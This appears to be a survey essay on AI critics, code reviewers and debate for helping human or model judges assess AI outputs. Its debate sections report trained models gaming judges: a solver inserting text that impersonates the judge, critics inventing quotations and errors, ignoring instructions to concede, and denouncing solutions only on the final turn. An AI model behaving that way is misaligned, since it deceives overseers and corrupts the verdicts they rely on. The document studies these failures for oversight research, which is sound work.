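In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI published the two best-known studies of critics meant to help people. In both, people noticed more faults when they had a model's critiques. The researchers didn't reward the critics for the verdicts people reached. When they measured those verdicts in side experiments, the critiques made little difference to them.

### Flaws in summaries

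Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. Some contractors worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could copy or edit them.

Contractors who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. In an earlier trial, contractors found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

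Longer lists could mean that people had accepted false criticisms. To check this, the researchers had some contractors write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record it. Other contractors found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones. People with help made more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. By the same figures, invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

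All these summaries had a planted flaw, so the test couldn't show whether critiques also lead people to reject good work. Of the summaries the model had written normally, contractors found fault with 54% when working alone and 78% when given help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Without ground truth for these summaries, it's unclear which ones deserved the lower ratings.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

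A critic can only help with flaws it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect some flaws but fail to explain them. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between the answers in two ways. One method used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had flaws. The other had the model critique each answer and asked a person how serious the problem was. If the model could explain every flaw it detected, the critiques should have led to choices as good as those based on its estimates.

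For summaries, the model's own estimates led to better choices than its critiques did, and this gap was no smaller for larger models. A logic puzzle gave a similar result. For addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques led to better choices, probably because a program with access to the right answer checked them, so a lucky guess about which digit was wrong counted as a good critique. The gap for summaries may also be partly misleading, since a model might recognise a careless writer's style without detecting any particular flaw.

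Saunders and colleagues trained their model by imitation. This does little to close a gap between the flaws a model detects and those it explains, because the model learns to point out what people would have pointed out. Rewarding rater accuracy would encourage the model to explain the other flaws it detects, although Bob's slow progress under B-convince suggests that this can be hard to learn.

McAleese and colleagues found that a critic can also catch bugs that a yes-or-no classifier misses. They trained classifiers to recognise programs that someone had inserted a bug into. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

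### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues called their critic CriticGPT. They built it from the same GPT-4 model as the version of ChatGPT they compared it with, and trained it by RLHF, with a reward model fitted to contractors' rankings of critiques. Contractors produced each ranking in two steps:

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor was also meant to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
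2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored several features of each critique and then ranked all four on overall quality.

Two contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary ChatGPT answer was better, but they agreed much more often when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered programs did far worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues, who trained them, suspect that disagreement between the contractors had produced a poor reward model.

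This was still an approval reward, since a critique could not change the verdict of a contractor who already knew that the program was faulty. If two critiques both named the bug, but one was too brief for anyone who didn't already know about the bug to understand, the contractor might score them equally. A rater-accuracy reward would favour the one that an uninformed rater could understand.

Approval has an advantage here, though, because a contractor can mark down an invented problem even when the program also has a real one. Most of the training programs contained a bug, so a rater-accuracy reward on them would have taught the critic to call every program buggy. To use that reward, the researchers would have needed correct programs too, and unaltered programs from ChatGPT aren't reliably correct.

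### How well did it find bugs?

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. CriticGPT also missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT. By a rough extrapolation, a larger model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to do as well.

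On programs with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time. Inserted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, so the researchers also used ordinary ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier contractor had caught. On these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a person's 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's at the same rate. These natural bugs were easier and less severe on average. Because a person had already found each one, the results provide little evidence about natural bugs that people tend to miss.

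Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. As a result, it was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs before the researchers added a search over several critiques.

### Missed bugs and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues found that, across their models, critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false alarm. They adjusted this balance by searching over critiques.

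Their method forces the critic to begin each comment by quoting part of the program. It generates four possible continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in four more ways. After four rounds it has produced 28 critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + k × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If k is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search selects the short critique. If k is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it selects the long one. Changing k could therefore make CriticGPT more thorough or more cautious without retraining it. The researchers' usual setting produced about four comments per program.

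The researchers did not know which setting was best for training. They wrote that the ideal test would be to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, but that this was too expensive. A cheaper test would be to measure how accurate raters' verdicts are at each setting. Under that test, an invented bug that any rater can dismiss in a few seconds would matter much less than one that takes an hour to disprove.

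People can also filter out false alarms. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were more thorough than critiques contractors wrote alone. The edited critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's originals but were no more thorough. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred the edited critiques to those written without CriticGPT 60% of the time.

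In its announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI wrote of this result that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure is how often a second contractor preferred the joint critique, not how often people judged programs correctly.

### Did people reach better verdicts?

McAleese and colleagues tested verdicts directly in an experiment described in an appendix. For hard problems from programming competitions, they paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code, and some also saw a model's critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference, even though the contractors found the harder pairs difficult and so had plenty of room to improve.

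The researchers blame an imbalance in effort. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so they had to generate many solutions to find a correct one, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and usually couldn't find the bug. They also used an early critic without the search, so the experiment doesn't show how much the finished CriticGPT would have helped.

Saunders and colleagues had a similar result in 2022. They asked people to choose the better of two answers, and treated the combined choice of five unassisted people as the truth. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate. The model's critiques helped only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. Since raters benefited from human critiques, the problem was more likely the quality of the model's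 critiques than the raters' ability to use them. But the combined choice was a weak measure of truth, because five people can all miss the same flaw.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on real training data. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor looked at the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

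This suggests that critiques can expose many errors in existing labels, but the gap between 24% and 6% has several possible causes. CriticGPT had selected the answers it considered suspicious, which would raise the higher figure even if its explanations were useless. The critiques may also have helped contractors see real flaws or persuaded them of false ones. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that contractors sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about an invented problem. Without ground truth, the check can't show how many of the new, lower ratings were right.

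The researchers also didn't test whether better critiques lead to better models. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the ratings, and that better ratings would improve the models trained on them. They acknowledged that this might not hold, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce others, and consistent errors in the ratings could make the trained model worse.

### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

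By late 2025, AI critics were reviewing far more code than any experiment had covered. They mostly review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex programming models. They say that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

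They deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. In their account, a comment is worth making if this value is positive:

pS − V − (1 − p)F

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the time it saves if so, V is the time needed to check it and F is the further time lost to a false alarm. Suppose that checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If catching a bug now would save two hours later, it is worth reporting when the reviewer is more than 21% sure of it. If catching it would save only 15 minutes, it is worth reporting only above 86%. A reward of one point for a correct verdict includes none of these quantities, so a developer using it for this purpose would have to add them.

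Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when an automated check supplies the reward for a model that writes code, because nobody has to read them and the model could learn a bad habit from a missed error. They therefore advise against using one reviewer both to supply rewards and to report errors to people.

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, and within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of comments. A code change takes some effort, so it is better evidence than a thumbs-up that a comment was correct, but it isn't proof. Programmers may accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument, or dismiss a correct warning. In a talk about the same work, Trębacz said that several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned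 that it was right only after investigating for an hour. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI had hired to evaluate the comments also struggled to tell which were correct. Rewarding the reviewer for approval in quick reactions would have penalised some of the most useful comments.

Other companies report similar kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer. This figure does not measure how many of the comments were correct. At Meta, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, found that an earlier AI reviewer made too many comments about style and too few about correctness, security and performance. They built a tool that points reviewers to the few parts of a change that most need attention. Their tests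 included changes with no known problem and credited the tool for flagging nothing in them. They evaluated the tool and its use within Meta, but did not measure whether its users judged code more accurately.

### Do people keep looking for bugs?

AI reviewers are now much better at finding bugs than CriticGPT's generation was. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from public projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was accepted and missed the rest. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, and Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Results fell by as much as 25.5% on two large private codebases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider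 project.

Part of the improvement came from making more comments: Opus 5 made about six on each change, and Opus 4.6 made about two. When only the first comment was counted, which the model ranked as most serious, Opus 5 found 42% of the bugs and Opus 4.6 found 36%. The test checks only for the one known bug, so it can't show whether the additional comments were mostly real problems or false alarms.

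Yang, He and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They add the bugs that people originally caught to those that only the model found, which assumes that people who had the model's review would search just as hard and would accept all its correct comments.

An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt this. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs containing 48 planted issues, from confusing documentation to serious bugs. The developers did a third of the 72 reviews alone. For another third they started from a review by GPT-4, and for the rest they started from a review that listed every planted issue and that they were told an AI had written.

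Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, both when working alone and when given GPT-4's review. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the issues on average. If the assisted developers had kept every correct comment and searched as well as those working alone, and their finds had overlapped with GPT-4's only by chance, they would have reported roughly 71%. Instead, they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had pointed to and added little of their own. They kept 89% of the issues it raised, which made their reviews longer, but the extra issues were mostly minor. They didn't save time or feel more confident.

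The experiment was small, and under its statistical model, the effect of GPT-4's review could have been anything from halving the odds of finding a given issue to nearly doubling them. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current reviewers, and a better review would have raised the total even if the developers had added nothing. Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted issue. But that list contained no false alarms, so accepting everything was the right strategy, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have rejected a convincing mistake.

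Developers still report related problems with much newer tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey about AI code review, describes comments that take a long time to verify and developers' worry that they haven't read a change closely enough after relying on the AI. Trębacz has also seen people at OpenAI begin to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release.

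Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments. This would preserve what people find on their own, but it would take more of their time. It would also let researchers record each person's verdict on the same program before and after seeing the AI's review, and compare both verdicts with the known bugs.

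## What do debate experiments show about rater accuracy?

In a debate, a model earns its reward by winning. Researchers usually measure how often the judge reaches the correct verdict, but the debaters gain nothing from it. Many recent experiments use a solver and a critic. The solver answers a question, the critic responds, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. The solver earns a point if the judge passes the answer, and the critic earns one if the judge fails it. A rater-accuracy reward would pay the critic differently:

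| Answer | Judge's verdict | Critic's reward for winning | Critic's reward for rater accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Fail | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Fail | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Pass | 0 | 1 |

The reward for winning and the reward for a correct verdict are identical when the answer is wrong and opposite when it is right. A critic rewarded for winning therefore has as much reason to invent a mistake as to expose a real one.

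### Why winning was supposed to be enough

Irving and colleagues expected that rewarding debaters for winning would lead judges to accurate verdicts, because they thought lies would be easier to refute than to tell. Suppose the critic invents an error in a long proof. The solver can point to the disputed step and show that it holds, and the judge has to check only that step. If this usually works, the critic does best by pointing out real errors, and the solver does best by giving answers that survive criticism.

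A mathematical argument also favors debate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026), a study of debate with small images, explains that a judge with one adviser can verify only answers that come with a proof the judge has time to check. If an opponent can challenge any step, the same judge can handle harder problems. With enough turns and perfect play, these include every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

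Real judges may respond to style as well as substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who was guilty in short detective stories. One model accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (exploiting a judge's tendency to rely on whatever they heard first). Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the true culprit.

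The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single trick. The figure overstates what a randomly chosen trick would do, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. But training also selects whatever sways the judge, so the selection is fairly realistic for a trained debater.

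### Debates about a hidden text

The early successes came from experiments in which the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models defend different answers to a question about the story. Model judges were 76% accurate and human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 48% and 60% for simple baselines. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

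Part of this gain comes from the quotations, since a judge who hasn't read the story learns something from almost any honest excerpt. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Judges who lacked the text were more accurate with debate than when answering alone, but the results were mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters. When models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy, where a single model argues its case.

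The previous two studies used existing models without training them to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate copies of itself, again about a story hidden from the judge. A debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training, although the reward did not depend on the correct answer. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such rise.

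Arnesen and colleagues then varied what the judge read, to find out which part of a debate was useful:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 68% |
| An argument for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both arguments together, written independently | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from seeing a case for both answers. Verdicts were just as accurate when each side gave only one speech, so refutation, which the theory depends on, had hardly any measurable effect.

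Training still led the debaters to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did. In this setting, quoting the story helped the debaters win and also informed the judge. But one of the two answers was always correct, so the judge only had to decide which case was stronger. A judge assessing a single answer from a solver doesn't have that advantage.

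### Training a solver and a critic together

By 2026, researchers were using debate to train the solver, on problems where the judge could see everything. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver, Alice, answered competition maths problems, the critic, Bob, criticised her solutions, and a weaker frozen judge voted on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. One network played both roles and learned from both. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

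They compared this with two ways of training Alice without Bob. One used the judge's verdict on her solution as the reward, and the other checked her final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough ceiling:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

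Debate closed about 45% of the gap, a modest gain of two points. The larger benefit was that Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when Bob was present. With the judge alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training, so sustained accuracy matters more than a slightly higher peak.

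Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A run with the judge alone at the same lower rate would help separate Bob's effect from that of the learning rate.

The reward overrode Bob's instructions to confirm correct solutions and criticise only faults that mattered. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way as a Bob instructed to argue against Alice. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether numbers had to be real.

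When Bob had no word limit and won almost every debate, Alice's accuracy fell sharply. A word limit prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading problems. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy nearly to the level debate had achieved with the stronger judge, even though neither debater argued well. Alice used her reply to write in capitals and make accusations of her own.

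Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau ran a similar experiment in 2026 with an open model, Qwen3-30B, as solver and critic. On maths problems with a much weaker judge, debate improved the solver more than the judge alone did, but less than checking answers did. However, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn everything in strong, emotional language. When the critic had two turns, it first said a solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Each method was trained only once, on fairly easy problems, so the comparison between methods is uncertain. The finding about the critic is more certain because the same behaviour appeared with a stronger judge, though more slowly.

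### How solutions can improve while verdicts get worse

The solver's training depends on how much more often right solutions pass than wrong ones, so it doesn't require most verdicts to be correct. Suppose 70% of the solver's solutions are right, and the judge passes 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, which makes its verdicts 78% accurate. If the critic then learns to call every solution wrong, and the judge passes only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, accuracy falls to about 50%. A right solution still earns 0.25 points more on average than a wrong one, so training continues to favour right solutions.

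Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, likewise says of its own experiments that the judge's signal has to be informative on average, as with any imperfect reward model. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge marked every solution wrong, right and wrong solutions would get the same reward and the solver would learn nothing. This may be what happened to Alice when Bob had no word limit.

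A signal that is informative only on average doesn't help a person who relies on the verdict. If a reviewer must decide whether to release a program, a critic that makes her reject 70% of working programs is a bad assistant, no matter how much its criticism improves the programmer.

### Does the critic need training?

An ordinary critic might be enough if the solver needs only an informative signal. Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 by selecting from many outputs instead of training the models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every solution-critique pair. Picking the highest-scoring solution from a group imitates training the solver, and picking the critique that lowers the score most imitates training the critic.

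The main results covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the decline. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than searching for the most damaging one.

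This seems to conflict with the results for Alice and Bob. In preliminary runs for that work, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and the researchers concluded that Bob had to learn alongside Alice. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. A solver trained over many steps can discover tricks that work on a fixed critic across all questions, which can't happen when choosing the best of ten solutions to one question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and suggests that a trained critic may become useful only once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

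Selecting a more damaging critique also doesn't guarantee a more truthful one. In one problem from the same experiments, the solver had to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching tree, and guessed a formula from a single example. Two critiques tested the formula on a tree with a centre and two ends, where it gives 6. One also got 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The other got 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

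Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The tree does show that the formula is wrong, but both critiques miscalculated. Selection favoured the critique whose mistake happened to support the correct verdict, and a rater-accuracy reward would have favoured it too.

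*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* also suggests that an opponent mainly limits losses in accuracy. A judge had to classify an image from four of its 36 squares, which the debaters chose. As a single adviser got better at choosing squares to persuade a frozen judge, its proposed answers became less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3% to 23%. With an opponent, accuracy stayed about level. But debate never did more than 2.9% better than an adviser that had not optimised its choices at all.

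### When good incentives produce no learning

One theoretical weakness of debate is that a dishonest model can make an argument whose flaw would take an impractical amount of computing to find. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way around this, in which a prover splits its claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one to examine further, ideally one where the estimator's probability is badly wrong. If both play well and the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, honesty gets the highest reward.

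In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play this game on questions about long stories. They rewarded the estimator for accuracy, much as one might reward a rater, by scoring its probabilities with the Brier score and using larger models to decide which claims were true. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed during training. In one transcript, the smaller claims had little to do with the original question, and the estimator gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50%.

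Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives and what the models can learn through training. The evidence is limited, because most of the experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters and updated the prover only about 20 times. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but those are also small by current standards. Because the prover hardly changed, we can't tell whether the reward would have made a more capable one honest. The experiment does illustrate that models must already be able to make relevant claims before a reward can favour the true ones.

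### When does a critic help a judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines what makes a critic useful. It pairs five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. It compares debate, where a critic may agree with the solver's answer or dispute it, with consultancy, where the solver argues for its own answer without a critic.

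The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking, without a critic and with one:

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain, in points | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
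| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. The differences in the last two pairings are small enough to be due to chance.

Critics helped in the three pairings where they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than a judge who had read only the answer, so it had little to add. Once they had a critique to read, those judges also stopped checking for themselves and summarised the critic's opinion, whereas the successful judges tested it. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough to make a critic helpful.

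Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the successful pairings, they accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones at roughly the same rate. Further rounds of argument changed almost nothing, since verdicts based on the critic's opening statement matched those based on the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

These conditions are only a reasonable hypothesis, because the experiment had just five pairings. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairings and both absent in two, so we can't tell which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. A developer needs only a few hundred labelled questions to test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

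None of these critics had been trained to win. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge largely adopted the critic's opinion. That works well when the critic's opinion is honest. If training rewarded the critic for getting answers rejected, its opinion would be weaker evidence of the truth, and it would matter much more whether the judge checked it.

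People may be better than models at using a debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate but gave weaker model judges no comparable benefit in most settings.

### Does the critic have to be honest?

Google DeepMind's team saw behaviour in its critics similar to what Wells and colleagues saw, but drew different conclusions. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team compares Bob to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case he can, whatever the truth. Users will see only Alice's first response, and the developers discard Bob after training. The team accepts that "Bob may lie", provided that Alice becomes more accurate.

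Wells and colleagues see important flaws in the rules, which give the critic no incentive to be honest and let it have the last word. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They are unsure whether these changes would work or would only lead to subtler tricks.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, and mainly over how long a solver can keep improving while its critic misleads the judge. Wells and colleagues concede that a dishonest critic may be acceptable to someone who cares only about the solutions. DeepMind's team calls Bob's empty rhetoric a pressing limitation, because the word limit used to curb it might also suppress real criticism.

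One experiment with the weakened judge gives some support to DeepMind's view. The researchers instructed Bob to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. He kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. But Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob could write at any length. A dishonest critic seems tolerable as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones after reading its criticism, and nobody has found a way to guarantee that without correct answers to check against.

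The attorney comparison doesn't work when the critic itself is the product, as with an AI code reviewer. Its users need to know whether the code is faulty, and a critic that labels all code faulty doesn't help them find out.

### What would paying for accuracy change?

Rewarding the critic for the rater's accuracy would remove its incentive to attack solutions it has identified as right. It would also make the critic less likely to attack solutions that are probably right, which could weaken the pressure on the solver.

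Suppose a critic notices a possible flaw in each of 100 solutions, and in each case there is a 20% chance that the flaw is real. If it says nothing, the judge passes all 100 and is right 80 times. If it raises the flaw every time, suppose the judge correctly fails 18 of the 20 wrong solutions. What happens to the 80 right ones depends on the judge:

| Critic's choice | Judge | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Correct verdicts |
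|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Either | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Raises every flaw | Careful | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 90 |
| Raises every flaw | Gullible | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 58 |

A critic rewarded for winning raises every flaw with either judge, while a critic rewarded for the judge's accuracy does best by raising flaws with the careful judge and staying quiet with the gullible one. The second approach is better for someone who needs reliable verdicts, because even the gullible judge is then right 80 times instead of 58.

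When the critic stays quiet, however, the solver gets no useful training signal, because all 100 solutions pass and the wrong ones get the same reward as the right ones. When the critic attacks every solution, the gullible judge passes 50% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so the solver is still rewarded more often for being correct. With a weak judge, then, the reward that gives the best verdicts can give the worst training signal for the solver. Both rewards lead the critic to criticize when the judge is careful.

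The critic could avoid some of this by saying how likely each flaw is to be real. If its reward were based on the Brier score of the judge's stated probability, the critic would do best by persuading the judge that each flaw has a 20% chance of being real. Rewarding the solver with the judge's probability that its solution is correct would at least favour solutions without suspected flaws, though it still wouldn't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones among these 100.

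A rater-accuracy reward may also be harder to learn from, as Bob's slow progress under B-convince suggests.

A developer with labels for only some questions could mix the two rewards. Suppose 10% of the questions have labels, the critic can't distinguish them from the rest, and the judge always follows the critic's advice. If the critic has correctly identified a solution as right, its expected reward is 0.9 for attacking the solution, which earns a point on questions without labels, and 0.1 for supporting it, which earns a point on questions with labels. To give supporting the higher expected reward, the developer would have to deduct more than 8 points for every successful attack on a right solution to a labeled question. Such large, rare penalties make the reward noisy, so training might be hard.

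Some changes to the debate rules need no labels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* recommends making the critic name its own answer after all the evidence has been presented, so that it can't win just by casting doubt. In two-turn debates about handwritten digits, though, solvers chose the right digit 88% of the time when the critic had to name an answer, compared with 93% when it only had to object.

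## Can a model stand in for the human rater during training?

In most of the training experiments so far, a model gave the verdicts, even when the aim was to help people. People would take too long. Suppose a developer trains a critic for 1,000 steps, with 64 programs per step and eight critiques per program. Giving one verdict per critique would require 512,000 verdicts. People would need 6,400 hours at 45 seconds per verdict, or more than 200 working years at 50 minutes, the time McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent on a piece of code. The developer can't collect the verdicts in advance either, because each step updates the critic, and the updated critic writes the critiques for the next step.

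A model can replace human raters only if the help that makes the model more accurate also makes them more accurate. Two earlier results are encouraging. Band and colleagues' human readers made much the same forecasts from a paragraph as the simulated reader did. People also accepted about half as many wrong answers from the model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained with a simulated listener. But in both experiments, readers had little to go on except the text. A model that knows the subject can reach the right verdict without any help, so its verdict is weak evidence about whether the help was good.

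### People and models reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates on the same 100 questions. For each question, they wrote a true claim and a false one about a scientific or technical development, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim was that it paid for research into such flights and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the claims over three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a claim and stated their confidence before reading the debate and again afterward.

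The people were native English speakers recruited online, who agreed not to look anything up. Ninety-two of the 507 read a debate and then judged the claims it was about. The models in this table had no special instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
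| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

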